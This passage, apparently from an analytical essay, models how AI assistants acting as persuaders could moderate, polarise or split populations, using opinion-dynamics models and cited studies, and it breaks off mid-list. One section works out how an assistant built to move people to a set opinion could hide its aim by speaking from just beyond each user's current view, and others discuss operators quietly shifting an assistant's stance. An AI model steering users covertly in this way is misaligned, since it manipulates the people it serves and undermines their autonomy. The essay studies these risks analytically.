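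Trials with real participants give the objection better support, showing that a chatbot can moderate people's views when its designer wants it to. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports two preregistered experiments with representative samples of Americans. In the first, with 811 people, a chatbot persuaded participants to take more moderate views on US support for Ukraine and reduced ideological polarisation by about 20 percentage points. In the second, with 838 people, a chatbot reduced participants' distance from moderate positions on immigration policy by about 10 points, roughly the same as human persuaders and a static text.

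A chatbot may not need a position to have this effect. In the *Beyond argumentation* experiments, a chatbot prompted people to set out the arguments for their own view. Participants with extreme positions became more moderate on gun regulation, and in a second experiment that also covered abortion and voter identification, they donated more to the other side's causes. The effect was concentrated among people who began with low confidence in their views and had little contact with the other party, so the most confident extremists, whom a moderating assistant would most need to reach, seem to have moved less.

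The models suggest a similar limit. If people listen only to views close to their own, an assistant at 0.5 has no effect on someone at 0.05 whose confidence range is 0.2. Under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the assistant influences everyone, but only modestly. An assistant at 0.4, the average of the two communities, would narrow the gap between them from 0.273 to 0.242 at an AI weight of 0.1, and to 0.217 at 0.2.

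Even where moderation works, it may reduce the variety of people's writing and ideas. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* summarises a 2026 opinion paper in which Zhivar Sourati, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues at the University of Southern California argue that a handful of shared chatbots is standardising how people write and reason. They also argue that groups produce fewer and less creative ideas with chatbots than by pooling their own. People who never use a chatbot would be affected too, through pressure to sound like those around them. Tsirtsis and colleagues model the same indirect influence for opinions. The opinion paper draws on earlier studies and doesn't test the population-wide claim, and style could become less varied without any change in political views.

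The benefit of a moderate assistant also lasts only as long as the assistant stays moderate. If its operator moved its position from 0.4 to 0.8, the average opinion in the two communities would rise from 0.40 to 0.476, but the gap between them would stay at 0.242. Someone tracking only the gap would not notice the shift.

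## Competing persuaders cancel out, and small advantages decide

An assistant that moved from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the average opinion, but a rival at 0 with as many users would pull it back. If competition generally works like this, the average should stay about where conversation alone would leave it, and any difference in strength should decide which way it moves. Averaging and copying models both predict that equal rivals cancel out on average, but they differ on how much a small advantage matters.

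### Two opposed outlets in an averaging model

Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, added two opposed media outlets to the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to represent pairs like CNN and Fox News. Each outlet keeps its opinion fixed while people talk, and each person follows exactly one outlet. The outlets' opinions depend on the population's average innate opinion, S, and a bias, γ, between 0 and 1. The high outlet reaches a fraction α of the population and holds the opinion (1 + γ)·S, capped at 1. The low outlet reaches everyone else and holds the opinion (1 − γ)·S. If S and γ are both 0.5, the outlets are at 0.75 and 0.25.

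When people update, their innate opinion has a weight of 1, their friends have a combined weight of d, and their outlet has a weight of β(d + 1), where β sets the outlets' strength:

new opinion = [s + (sum of friends' opinions, each times its weight) + β(d + 1)·(outlet's position)] / [(1 + β)(d + 1)]

The average is easy to find in a regular network, where everyone has the same d and friends influence each other equally. Talk then leaves the population's average, X, unchanged, so friends contribute d·X on average. If P is the average position of the outlets that people follow, the resting point satisfies

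(1 + β)(d + 1)·X = S + d·X + β(d + 1)·P

Subtracting d·X from both sides gives [1 + β(d + 1)]·X = S + β(d + 1)·P. Since a fraction α of people hear (1 + γ)·S and the rest hear (1 − γ)·S, P equals S·[1 + γ(2α − 1)]. Substituting this gives

X = S × [1 + γ·β(d + 1)(2α − 1) / (β(d + 1) + 1)]

The quantity β(d + 1) compares the weight of the outlet with the weight of the innate opinion. When it is 1, people weigh the two equally, and the average settles halfway between S and P. With γ = 0.5 the results are:

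| Reach of the high outlet | Change in the average | Average, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 0.500 |
| 60% | +5% | 0.525 |
| 100% | +25% | 0.625 |

In a single round, an outlet's gain is proportional to its lead in audience share, so a small advantage produces a small shift. An outlet with 60% of the audience leads by 20 percentage points and gains a fifth of what a monopoly would.

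Outlets are powerful in this model because innate opinions are weak. A person's innate opinion always has a weight of 1, however many friends they have. In the Facebook data that Out and colleagues used, people have about 44 friends on average. If each friend also has a weight of 1, the innate opinion gets only 1/45 of the total weight when there are no outlets. An outlet therefore needs only about 2% of the total influence on that person to match it. With a stubbornness of 0.3, as in the two-community example, the outlet would need far more.

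### Repeated rounds

A small lead can grow if the contest repeats. Out and colleagues model this as a series of periods, each of which could be a new public issue. At the start of each period, people's innate opinion becomes the one they settled on in the last period, and the outlets move to (1 + γ) and (1 − γ) times the new average. The multiplier then applies again. With 60% reach and the numbers above, the average rises by 5% per period, from 0.5 to 0.525 to 0.551, and passes 0.67 after six periods. The high outlet has then reached the end of the scale, which is how Out and colleagues define a radicalised network.

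A lead of any size eventually has this effect on a regular network, but smaller leads can take far longer. An outlet with 51% reach would need 58 periods. Out and colleagues also simulated a regular network of 4,039 people in which one outlet had one more follower than the other, and opinions still radicalised after many periods. With the numbers above, the formula gives about 4,650 periods for that lead, or nearly 390 years at one public issue a month.

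The result also depends on the outlets moving ahead of the public. If they stayed at 0.75 and 0.25 while people's innate opinions kept resetting, 60% reach for the higher outlet would bring the average only to 0.55, the mean of the two positions weighted by reach. When the outlets move, the higher one shifts further up each time the average rises, so it stays above the average and keeps pulling it up.

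Setting positions as percentages of the average makes the model treat the two sides differently. With 60% reach and γ = 0.5, the high outlet raises the average only to 0.75, because its own position cannot exceed 1 while its rival's stays at half the average. If the low outlet has the 60% reach instead, the average keeps falling towards 0 by 5% per period. Swapping the labels "for" and "against" would therefore change the forecast, which is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its end point.

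On real networks, outlets with equally large audiences did not balance each other. Out and colleagues simulated a Facebook network of 4,039 users and a Wikipedia network of 7,115, removing one random user from each so that the outlets could have exactly equal audiences. The average opinion went to 0 in some of the 20 runs and to 1 in the others, whereas in regular networks of the same size it did not move. This is probably because the model weights each follower by their number of links plus one, so two audiences of the same size can differ in influence. Rival AI companies with the same number of users could differ in the same way.

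Even exactly equal rivals change people's opinions. On a regular network the average opinion never changes, but after many periods each person's opinion depends only on the outlets' positions, who follows which outlet, and the network. If the outlets are strong compared with innate opinions, everyone ends up close to the outlet they follow.

### A persuader that listens

These results all assume that outlets keep their opinions fixed while people talk. Out and colleagues also considered a single outlet that updates its opinion like everyone else, and found that it can raise the total of people's opinions by a factor of at most 1 + (1 + γ)/n, where n is the number of people. For 1,000 people and γ = 0.5, the limit is a 0.15% increase, compared with 25% for the monopoly with a fixed opinion.

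This happens because links in this model work in both directions. When everyone updates, conversation keeps the sum of all opinions, including the outlet's, constant. The outlet can therefore shift the sum of other people's opinions only if its own opinion moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An outlet linked to 1,000 people is also influenced by all of them. If β(d + 1) = 1, its innate opinion gets a weight of only about one part in a thousand, and its expressed opinion drifts to the average of its audience's.

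AI assistants are unlikely to be swayed this easily. An assistant that moves toward its users' opinions as much as the chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did keeps most of its influence on the average opinion. It also starts each conversation from its trained position, while the updating outlet never returns to its starting position.

### The same average with different divisions

Suppose two assistants, at 0 and 0.8, compete for the two communities with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.6. Each person uses one assistant, with an AI weight of 0.1, and stubbornness is 0.3 as before. The assistants' average position is 0.4, the same as the average innate opinion, so as long as each has half the users the population's average stays at 0.40. What happens to the gap between the communities depends on who uses which:

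| Who uses which assistant | Average | Gap between communities |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.40 | 0.273 |
| Random half of each community uses each | 0.40 | 0.242 |
| Each community uses the one nearer its own view | 0.40 | 0.355 |
| Each community uses the one further from its own view | 0.40 | 0.129 |

With random audiences, the gap between communities is the same as under one shared assistant at 0.4, but a new gap opens inside each community. Two neighbours who hear the same friends but different assistants differ by 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.056. In community A, users of the lower assistant settle at about 0.251 and users of the higher one at 0.307. If people talked only to others who used the same assistant, they would reinforce each other's shift, and the difference would grow to 0.056/0.37, or about 0.151.

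When each community chooses the nearer assistant, the equation for the gap gains a term for the 0.8 between the assistants' positions:

B − A = 0.12 + 0.504·(B − A) + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8

This gives a gap of 0.176/0.496 ≈ 0.355, with A at about 0.223 and B at 0.577. The assistants have undone most of what conversation did to bring the communities together, but anyone who tracked only the average would conclude that the assistants had no effect.

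A modest lead in users makes little difference here. If the assistant at 0.8 had a random 60% of each community as users, the average opinion would rise from 0.40 to about 0.415, a fifth of the 0.076 rise that assistant would produce if it were the only one. Innate opinions stop the lead from growing.

DeGroot's model has no innate opinions, so the rival assistants determine where opinions settle. If each community used the assistant nearer its own view, the average would still be 0.40, but the communities would stay 0.286 apart instead of reaching the usual consensus for as long as people used the assistants. Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019), in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation*, found the same pattern in a close relative of this model. When they gave two members of a population in full agreement equal and opposite biases, opinions spread out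 between those two people and stayed that way. The disagreement was larger in networks with pronounced communities and smaller in networks with many shortcuts between distant people.

If everyone can meet everyone, the division disappears but the rivals still set the outcome. Pérez-Llanos, Pinasco and colleagues (2018), in *Opinion Formation Models with Heterogeneous Persuasion and Zealotry*, gave each simulated person a persuasive power and a willingness to be persuaded, and included some people who never change their minds. When random influences are negligible, everyone who can be persuaded ends up at the average opinion of those who never change their minds, weighted by persuasive power. Two assistants with fixed opinions of 0 and 0.8 and equal persuasive power would bring the population to 0.40, whatever it believed before. If the second had 60% of the persuasive power, the population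 would end at 0.48.

### Copying: the voter model with zealots

In the voter model, a single zealot, meaning a source whose opinion never changes, eventually converts any finite population. Mobilia showed in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (2003) that infinite populations can behave differently. On an infinite line or flat grid, the zealot still converts everyone, though very slowly on the grid. In three or more dimensions, its influence fades with distance, because the chain of copying behind a distant voter's opinion may never lead back to the zealot.

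With zealots on both sides, unanimity is impossible, and the share in favour keeps fluctuating. To see how, take n persuadable people who can copy anyone, with Z₊ zealots in favour and Z₋ against. Suppose k of the persuadable people are currently in favour. The number rises to k + 1 when one of the n − k opponents copies one of the k + Z₊ supporters, and it falls back when one of the k + 1 supporters copies an opponent:

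rate from k to k + 1 ∝ (n − k)·(k + Z₊)

rate from k + 1 to k ∝ (k + 1)·(n − k − 1 + Z₋)

With one zealot on each side, the rate of moving from k to k + 1 supporters and the rate of moving back both equal (n − k)·(k + 1). The population therefore spends as much time with k supporters as with k + 1, for every k. This makes every number of supporters from 0 to n equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1), as *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (2026) also derives. Two opposed zealots of equal strength cancel out on average, but support at any given time can be far from an even split.

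More zealots hold the population closer to the middle. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, showed that the average share in favour equals the zealots' own ratio, Z₊/(Z₊ + Z₋), and that the spread around it depends on the number of zealots and not on the size of the population. In a large, fully mixed population the share follows a Beta(Z₊, Z₋) distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation is

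√[m(1 − m) / (Z₊ + Z₋ + 1)], where m is the average share

When the two sides have equal numbers of zealots, the standard deviation of the share in favour is 0.29 with one zealot a side, 0.11 with ten and 0.035 with a hundred. In a population of a million, a hundred zealots on each side would therefore keep the share in favour between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. Mobilia and colleagues compared these fluctuations with American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, in which the winner's share ranged from about 48% to 61%. The resemblance is only qualitative, but the model accounts for why democracies don't drift to unanimity, which the plain voter model cannot.

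Small advantages matter much more here than in the two-community example. Suppose that 55% of the zealots are in favour, so the average share is 55% whatever their number. The larger their number, the less chance there is that random fluctuations will hide the advantage:

| Zealots in favour and against | Standard deviation | Chance of a majority in favour at a given time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 9 | 0.109 | 68% |
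| 55 and 45 | 0.050 | 84% |
| 550 and 450 | 0.016 | 99.9% |

The number of zealots represents the persuaders' total weight, so dividing that weight among two assistants or twenty makes no difference as long as the total on each side is the same. The formula also allows fractions of a zealot, which *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) interprets as a weighted external influence. If people copy an AI with probability a and a random person otherwise, the AI systems together act like n·a/(1 − a) zealots. Among a million people, a = 0.01 is equivalent to about 10,100 zealots, which gives a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

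Taken literally, the voter model implies that rival assistants with any noticeable AI weight would determine how opinion divides in a large population. At a weight of 0.01, the influence of people's original opinions falls by about two thirds with every hundred updates per person, and the share in favour approaches the assistants' ratio. An advantage of 55 to 45 would then make a majority almost certain. In the two-community example, with an AI weight of 0.1, the same advantage would raise the average opinion by less than 0.01. The forecasts differ mostly because people in the voter model have no innate views to return to.

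### Weak sources, separate audiences and committed people

*Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources* (Bhat and Redner, 2019) studies two opposed news sources in the voter model. A source's strength is its influence on each person it reaches, measured in ordinary neighbours, multiplied by its reach. That influence can be less than one neighbour's. If both sources have a strength below 1, the population is nearly unanimous most of the time, sometimes for one option and sometimes for the other. If both strengths are exactly 1, every split is equally likely. If both are above 1, a 50–50 split is the most common.

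Strong opposed sources also make unanimity very rare. Without any sources, doubling the population doubles the time to reach unanimity. If both sources have a strength of 2, doubling the population quadruples that time. When the strengths differ, the weaker source determines how the time grows. In simulations with strengths of 1.5 and 0.5, the time grew in proportion to the population, as it does with no sources. A rival therefore prevents agreement only if it has more influence than one ordinary neighbour.

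The weak case probably matters little for AI assistants. In Bhat and Redner's main model everyone is connected to everyone, so a source with the weight of one neighbour supplies only about 1/n of the influence on a person, where n is the population size. In a large population, an assistant with a measurable AI weight is far above that share.

Bhat and Redner also modelled two communities with a source each, which is a copying version of two communities that each use the nearer assistant. When few links joined the communities, the population spent much of its time near a state in which each community agreed unanimously with its own source. They call this state maximally polarised, although the overall split is 50–50, the same as when rival sources share a single mixed audience. If two communities each take 10% of their human influence from the other, opposed assistants with an AI weight of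 0.1 would hold the average share in favour at about 32% in one and 68% in the other.

The effect of opposed persuaders also depends on how far apart they are. In simulations by Mobilia and colleagues on a square grid, two adjacent zealots with opposing opinions largely cancelled each other out, and the other voters tended towards unanimity despite them. When the zealots were far apart, each had more influence on the voters around it, and divided opinions were common. By analogy, two assistants that compete for the same few users might leave the rest of the population much as if neither existed.

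Competition also makes a majority harder to win when there are more than two options. *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models* (2022) shows that one zealot for each option makes every possible division of a fully mixed population equally likely. In a large population, the chance that some option holds more than half is therefore 75% with three options, 31% with five and 2% with ten. The paper's simulations on other networks match its result for fully mixed populations.

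Committed people can cancel out an AI persuader without a rival AI. Fotouhi and Rabbat (2012), in *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics*, asked how many people who never change their minds are needed to offset a media bias that reaches everyone. In a fully mixed voter model, a persuader with AI weight *a* gets only a 50–50 split if a fraction *a*/(1 + *a*) of the population is firmly on the other side. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 9% of people.

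These balances rely on each person copying one contact at a time. *A Phase Transition for Opinion Dynamics with Competing Biases* (Capannoli, Cruciani and colleagues, 2025) models people who adopt a new option only after seeing it in at least two contacts. In this model, an outside push above a certain threshold quickly converts everyone.

One way to relax such rules is to replace the simulated voters with language models, but this makes a small advantage hard to measure. According to *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026), a population of language-model agents may move towards one side because of persuasion or because the underlying model already leaned that way. Two equally strong persuaders could then look unequal, and a researcher would need to run the same population without persuaders to separate the two causes.

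## Competing persuaders split the population

Rival persuaders can cancel each other out only if the same people listen to both. In the Deffuant and Hegselmann-Krause models, each persuader draws in the people whose confidence range, ε, includes its position. A rival on the far side of the scale cannot win them back, because its position is now outside their range. Competition should then divide the population into camps around the persuaders.

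### How fixed positions pull people apart

Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with ε = 0.35, adding assistants at 0 and 0.8 drives the same two communities, at 0.2 and 0.6, further apart. Community A is 0.2 from the lower assistant and 0.6 from the higher one, so it responds only to the lower. Community B responds only to the higher. The communities ignore each other because they are 0.4 apart. Each moves to its own assistant's position, which leaves them 0.8 apart, twice the original distance. The assistants' weight affects only how long this takes. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the same two assistants left a gap of 0.355, because innate opinions limited how far people moved.

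The communities would also stay divided, at 0 and 0.8, if both assistants disappeared, because neither community has anyone within range to pull it back.

A single assistant at 0.4 has the opposite effect. It is 0.2 from each community, so both move towards it. Once they are within 0.35 of each other, they also influence each other, and everyone settles at 0.4. A shared assistant in a central position can therefore bring two communities together, as open-minded people did in the simulations by Weisbuch and colleagues.

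The table gives the final gap between the communities for other values of ε. Each assistant counts as much as a ninth of the population, so its AI weight is 0.1 for someone who hears that assistant and everybody else.

| Confidence range | No AI | One assistant at 0.4 | Rivals at 0 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to just under 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 to just under 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
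| 0.44 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rival assistants split this population only in the second row. Raising ε from 0.39 to 0.40 cuts the final gap from 0.8 to 0.08, because the two communities can now influence each other. When ε is 0.44 or higher, conversation brings each community within range of the assistant on the opposite side, and the rivals' effects cancel out as they do in averaging models.

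Chance matters more under Deffuant's rule, where people meet one source at a time. Suppose a person at 0.5 meets persuaders at 0.2 and 0.8, with ε = 0.4, and moves halfway towards whichever one they meet. If they meet the higher persuader first, they move to 0.65. The lower persuader is now 0.45 away, so they ignore it from then on. If they meet the lower one first, they move to 0.35 and ignore the higher one instead. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, the same person would average the two persuaders and stay at 0.5.

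If ε exceeds 0.6, both persuaders always stay in range, and the person's opinion moves back and forth between them without settling. People who meet the persuaders in a different order hold different opinions at any moment, so a wider range does not bring agreement here.

### When more persuasion wins fewer people

In averaging models, a stronger persuader always moves people further, but in models with a confidence range, a persuader can be too strong. Suppose the confidence range ε is 0.24, two people hold opinions at 0.5 and 0.7, and a persuader holds one at 0.9. The person at 0.5 cannot hear the persuader directly, but can hear the person at 0.7, who can hear the persuader.

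With one persuader, the nearer person stays at 0.7 in the first round, which is the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The further person moves up to 0.6. After the second round the further person is at 0.65 and the nearer at 0.73, and after the third they are at 0.69 and 0.76. The further person is now within 0.24 of the persuader, and both people converge to 0.9.

Ten identical persuaders pull the nearer person to (0.5 + 0.7 + 10 × 0.9)/12 = 0.85 in a single round. The further person moves to 0.6 as before. The two are now 0.25 apart, just out of range, so the further person hears nobody and stays at 0.6, whereas a single persuader won over both people.

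With m persuaders, the gap between the two people after the first round is 0.3·m/(m + 2). It never gets wider while they remain in contact, so at ε = 0.24 up to eight persuaders win both people and nine or more win only one. The largest number that can win both is four at ε = 0.20, ten at 0.25 and 28 at 0.28. At 0.30 there is no limit, because the gap stays below 0.3 for any number of persuaders.

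A persuader can also be too weak. Put three people at 0.5 instead of one, and keep everything else the same:

| Identical persuaders at 0.9 | Where the four people end up |
|---|---|
| 1 | All four at about 0.57 |
| 2 to 8 | All four at 0.9 |
| 9 or more | One at 0.9, three at 0.55 |

A lone persuader loses the nearer person because the other three pull that person down to 0.62, out of the persuader's range. A moderate number of persuaders keep that person in a position to pull the others up.

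Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found the same pattern in a larger population. The model has 50 ordinary people spread evenly over the scale and a group of radicals who never leave 0.9. Hegselmann tried every group size from 1 to 50 radicals at 50 values of ε between 0.01 and 0.5, and counted how many ordinary people ended up at 0.9. For some values of ε, the count fell slightly as the number of radicals grew. For others, a few radicals drew nobody to 0.9, a somewhat larger group suddenly drew everybody, and a still larger group drew fewer. In one run with five radicals and ε = 0.2, the chain of people who passed on the radicals' influence broke in the fourth round.

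Hegselmann also let people become less open-minded by averaging their confidence ranges with those of the people they listened to. The radicals had a range of zero, so anybody they influenced ended up with a narrower range. This made the radicals less successful, and they needed a much wider initial range to win everybody. However, Hegselmann ran each combination only once, always with the same evenly spaced starting opinions. He points out that random starting opinions bunch up in places, which might change the results.

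The split depends on the persuaders' combined weight, not their number. Hegselmann notes that a group of m radicals is mathematically the same as one charismatic leader who counts m times. One assistant with ten times the weight would therefore also lose the more distant person, while ten assistants that shared the weight of one would win over both people.

Too much weight also limits a central assistant's ability to bring people together. Shifting the first example down the scale by 0.4 puts the assistant at 0.5 and the two people at 0.1 and 0.3. If the assistant counts as one person, both people eventually join it. If it counts as ten, it draws in the person at 0.3, while the other moves to 0.2 and has nobody close enough to listen to. An assistant that people consulted constantly could gather the moderates so quickly that the most extreme people would have nobody left to moderate them.

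### Media accounts on real networks

In these examples, everyone can hear everyone within range, but on a social network, people hear only the accounts they follow. Brooks and Porter (2019), in *A Model for the Influence of Media on the Ideology of Content*, tested whether extra persuaders still backfire on such networks. They used Facebook friendship networks from American universities, beginning with the 962 connected users at Reed College. They spread these users' opinions evenly across a scale from 0 to 1, set ε to 0.25, and added media accounts that all pushed the same position, 0.95. Each media account had the same number of randomly chosen followers. The identical accounts could represent several outlets with one message, or one outlet with many fake accounts.

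Impact is people's average distance from the media position without media, divided by their average distance with media. A value of 1 means no effect, and 2 means the media halved the distance. With few accounts or few followers, impact stayed close to 1. It often rose above 2 for moderate numbers of both, and fell back to between 1 and 2 when there were many accounts with many followers. In those runs, the population split very quickly and a smaller share joined the media. The other university networks also had their highest impact at moderate numbers.

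Brooks and Porter ran 500 simulations on random networks of 100 people. Everyone converged on the media position mainly when the number of media accounts was moderate, such as 15. With 30, the population did not reach agreement. The pattern held when people weighted their own opinion three, five or ten times as heavily as anyone else's.

The size of the effect varies much more than its shape. In random networks where each person followed about a quarter of the others, the highest impact was 1.4 with 50 people and 88 with 1,000. The most effective number of accounts also differed between network types. The model therefore suggests that persuasion can backfire, but it can't be used to predict how many AI accounts would be too many for a real population.

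Brooks and Porter modelled competition among 103 real news outlets, using a published chart that rates their political slant and quality. They gave each outlet simulated followers in proportion to its Twitter following, choosing the users whose opinions were closest to its own. They also changed the confidence rule so that users accepted a view at the edge of their range only if its quality was perfect, and accepted a view identical to their own whatever its quality. Two main camps formed, one near the political centre with a quality of about 0.75 out of 1, and the other conservative with a quality of about 0.4. The conservative camp ended near the position of Fox News, which 28% of the simulated users followed.

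More than a hundred persuaders produced two camps because many of the outlets had similar positions and a few had most of the followers. Brooks and Porter attribute the divide to the spread of the outlets, but part of it comes from the set-up, since every user began with the outlets nearest to their own opinion. The quality rule matters for AI because it lets a persuader with better content influence people whose opinions are further from its own. An assistant that people considered reliable could influence users who would ignore a less trusted source with the same position.

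### When one extreme takes everyone

Evenly matched persuaders at the two ends of the scale do not always split the population. In *How can extremism prevail?*, Deffuant, Amblard and colleagues (2002) placed equal numbers of confident extremists at each end and found three outcomes: most people stayed near the centre, they split between the extremes, or nearly all of them joined one extreme.

Their model gives each person an opinion and an uncertainty, which is how far from that opinion a view can be and still be acceptable to them. When two people meet, the speaker's influence depends on the share of the speaker's acceptable range that lies inside the listener's, so confident people have more influence. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose an extremist at 1 with an uncertainty of 0.05 meets a moderate at 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.6. The extremist's narrow range lies entirely inside the moderate's,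 so the extremist has full influence. If people move halfway towards a fully influential partner, the moderate moves to 0.8 and their uncertainty drops to 0.325. The extremist doesn't move, because only a small part of the moderate's range overlaps with the extremist's. Moderates who meet extremists therefore become more extreme and more certain.

The results depended mainly on how uncertain the moderates were at the start. Three runs, each with 200 people and uncertainties rescaled to the 0 to 1 scale, illustrate the outcomes:

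| Moderates' uncertainty | Extremists in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 4% of moderates joined an extreme; the rest stayed near the centre |
| 0.6 | 25% | 43% joined one extreme and 56% the other |
| 0.7 | 10% | 98% joined the same extreme |

The last result surprised Deffuant and colleagues because both sides had the same number of extremists. The moderates first gathered near the centre and became more certain as they agreed with one another. By chance, their cluster was slightly closer to one end, so it lost contact with the extremists at the other end. The extremists at the nearer end then gradually drew it towards them. With the same settings and a different random start, the cluster formed close enough to the middle to lose contact with both ends, and only one moderate became an extremist.

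Two equally strong AI persuaders could therefore produce a lasting majority for one of them, and their strengths would not predict which one. The majority could also take a long time to appear. *Persuasion dynamics*, a paper on the same family of models, reports that populations settle quickly at the centre and slowly at the extremes. A study that ended early would find a moderate consensus when the drift away from it was just beginning.

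Deffuant and colleagues checked whether these outcomes depended on their particular rule. With a fixed range and a sharp cut-off, the population split between both extremes only when the range was about 0.2 to 0.25, where it would have formed two camps even without extremists. It went to one extreme when the range was around 0.5, and always stayed near the centre when the range was above 0.6. In a version where people's uncertainty shrank quickly as they agreed, neither extreme ever took over and splits were very rare. A split is one of several possible results of competition, and in most versions it occurs only under a narrow set of conditions.

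The winner can change just as abruptly. Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, put two rival groups with fixed opinions into the Hegselmann-Krause model and found that small changes in the settings could move all the ordinary people from one group to the other. Suppose everyone stands at 0.5, ε is 0.3, and rival persuaders stand at 0.21 and 0.81. Only the lower persuader is within range, so it wins everyone. If both persuaders move down by 0.02, only the higher one is within range and everyone moves to its side instead, whatever the persuaders' relative weights.

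Glass and Glass also found many cases in which a group did best with an intermediate size and a position between the center and the extremes. Rival groups with fixed opinions made the population more moderate in a range of circumstances.

### The network and the sharpness of the cut-off

Forecasting a split requires knowing both ε and who is connected to whom, because the network affects the value of ε at which a population stops agreeing. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (Molignini, 2025) simulates the Hegselmann-Krause rule without persuaders on random networks of 50 to 500 people. When everyone is connected to everyone else, at least 90% of people end up with one opinion once ε passes about 0.2 in large populations, or about 0.25 with 100 people. Sparse networks can need an ε of up to 0.5 for everyone to agree. In large networks where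 a few people have very many connections, 90% agreement can occur at almost any ε, because someone is likely to link groups that would otherwise lose contact.

Adding connections can also break up agreement. When ε was near 0.2 and fewer than about 15% of the possible links existed, extra links at first helped people agree and then divided them again. Molignini suggests that the extra links strengthen local groups, which then stop listening to one another. In a network of 200 people with about 5% of the possible links, a majority could come to share one opinion when ε was as low as 0.13. An AI that introduced people to more contacts could therefore help or hinder agreement, depending on how connected they already were.

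The most serious objection to the split forecast concerns the cut-off itself. Someone who gives full weight to a view 0.24 away and none at all to a view 0.25 away is hard to believe in, and the example of ten persuaders depends on exactly that difference. Brooks, Chodrow and Porter (2022), in *Emergence of Polarization in a Sigmoidal Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics*, replace the sharp cut-off with a smooth one:

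weight given to a view at distance d = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(d² − δ)))

The weight is one half where d² equals δ, and γ sets how steeply it falls. At γ = 0, all views count equally and the model becomes simple averaging. As γ grows, the model approaches the Hegselmann-Krause rule.

The smooth version can be applied to the person whom the ten persuaders left behind at 0.6. Set δ to 0.24², so that the weight falls to one half at the old cut-off, and assume that the other person has joined the persuaders at 0.9. The person at 0.6 now averages their own opinion with eleven distant ones:

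| Steepness, γ | Weight of each view 0.3 away | Rounds until the person is within 0.24 of the persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8% | 1 |
| 300 | 0.006% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | About 60 billion |

Unless the cut-off is extremely steep, the person joins the persuaders fairly soon. Even a tiny weight on distant views is enough when nothing pulls the other way, because each small step brings the person closer and makes the next step larger. The claim that too many persuaders lose people permanently is therefore much less well supported than the claim that they slow persuasion down.

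Rivals make a division more durable, because each one holds its own camp in place. Brooks and colleagues studied networks that included people with fixed, opposing opinions. At γ = 0, a network has only one resting state, whatever people believed at the start. In a small network based on a real karate club, that state left people scattered between the two fixed opinions. At higher values of γ, other resting states appeared, including some in which the club divided sharply into two opinion groups. When there are several resting states, a population's starting opinions determine which one it reaches. Rivals can therefore still split a population under a smooth cut-off, provided that people give distant views very little weight. Experiments would have to test whether people do this.

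### Persuaders that start close and move gradually

All the persuaders so far announce a fixed position, so people can ignore them. A chatbot can start near the user's opinion and move as the user moves. *From graphons to real-world networks* (2026) includes a medium roughly like this. The medium's push towards a target opinion can change over time, and it affects only people whose opinions fall within a certain band, such as those who see the question as open to debate.

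In the earlier example of two communities with ε = 0.35, suppose an assistant is designed to move everyone to 0.8. If it states that position openly, community A, at 0.2, ignores it. It can instead tell each person something 0.35 above their current opinion, up to a maximum of 0.8. With an AI weight of 0.1, this moves community A up by 0.035 per round. After eight rounds, the community is close enough for the assistant to state 0.8 openly, and after about 40 rounds in total, it is within 0.01 of 0.8.

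This works because everyone moves together. If the assistant talked to only one member of community A, and that person took half of their influence from friends who stayed at 0.2, they would stop at 0.27, where the friends' pull would balance the assistant's. Gradual persuasion depends much more on how many people the assistant reaches than one would guess from individual conversations.

Two rivals using this method would not split the population. Suppose that assistants with aims of 0 and 0.8 each have an AI weight of 0.1 and adapt to every user. Community A now hears from both. The lower assistant is 0.2 away because it has already reached its aim, while the higher one speaks from 0.35 away and so pulls harder. Community A therefore moves up, and community B moves down for the same reason. After two rounds the communities are close enough to hear each other, and they eventually agree at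 0.40. When the same rivals held fixed positions, they drove the communities 0.8 apart.

If the higher assistant had 55% of the combined weight, both communities would settle at about 0.51 instead. A confidence range protects people from persuaders whose positions stay far from their own, but once persuaders adapt, their relative strength matters again.

Chatbots may do some of this without any plan. The one in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues closed about a third of its initial distance from the user. An assistant at 0.8 that did the same with community A would end up 0.4 away instead of 0.6, which would be close enough to influence people with a range of 0.4 but not those with a range of 0.35.

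## Persuaders that choose their aims and targets

The equations in the models so far contain only positions, weights and reach, so their predictions don't depend on who owns a persuader. In the two-community example, rival assistants at 0 and 0.8, each used by the community nearer its own view, left a gap of 0.355. One company could produce the same gap with a single assistant that argued for 0 in community A and 0.8 in community B. The number of owners therefore matters less than what each owner wants.

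An owner may also have a goal other than moving people to a fixed position. A government might want a public that is easy to steer later, and a party might want 51% of the vote and not care about the average opinion.

### Why a single ruler might prefer an even split

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, asks what distribution of opinion a ruling elite would choose if AI made persuasion cheap. People in this model do not influence one another. Each person supports one of two policies, and each period has four steps:

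1. Chance determines which policy the elite now wants. It wants policy 1 with probability π, whatever it wanted before.
2. The elite can pay to change p, the share of the public that supports policy 1.
3. The policy with majority support goes ahead. At exactly 50%, the elite chooses.
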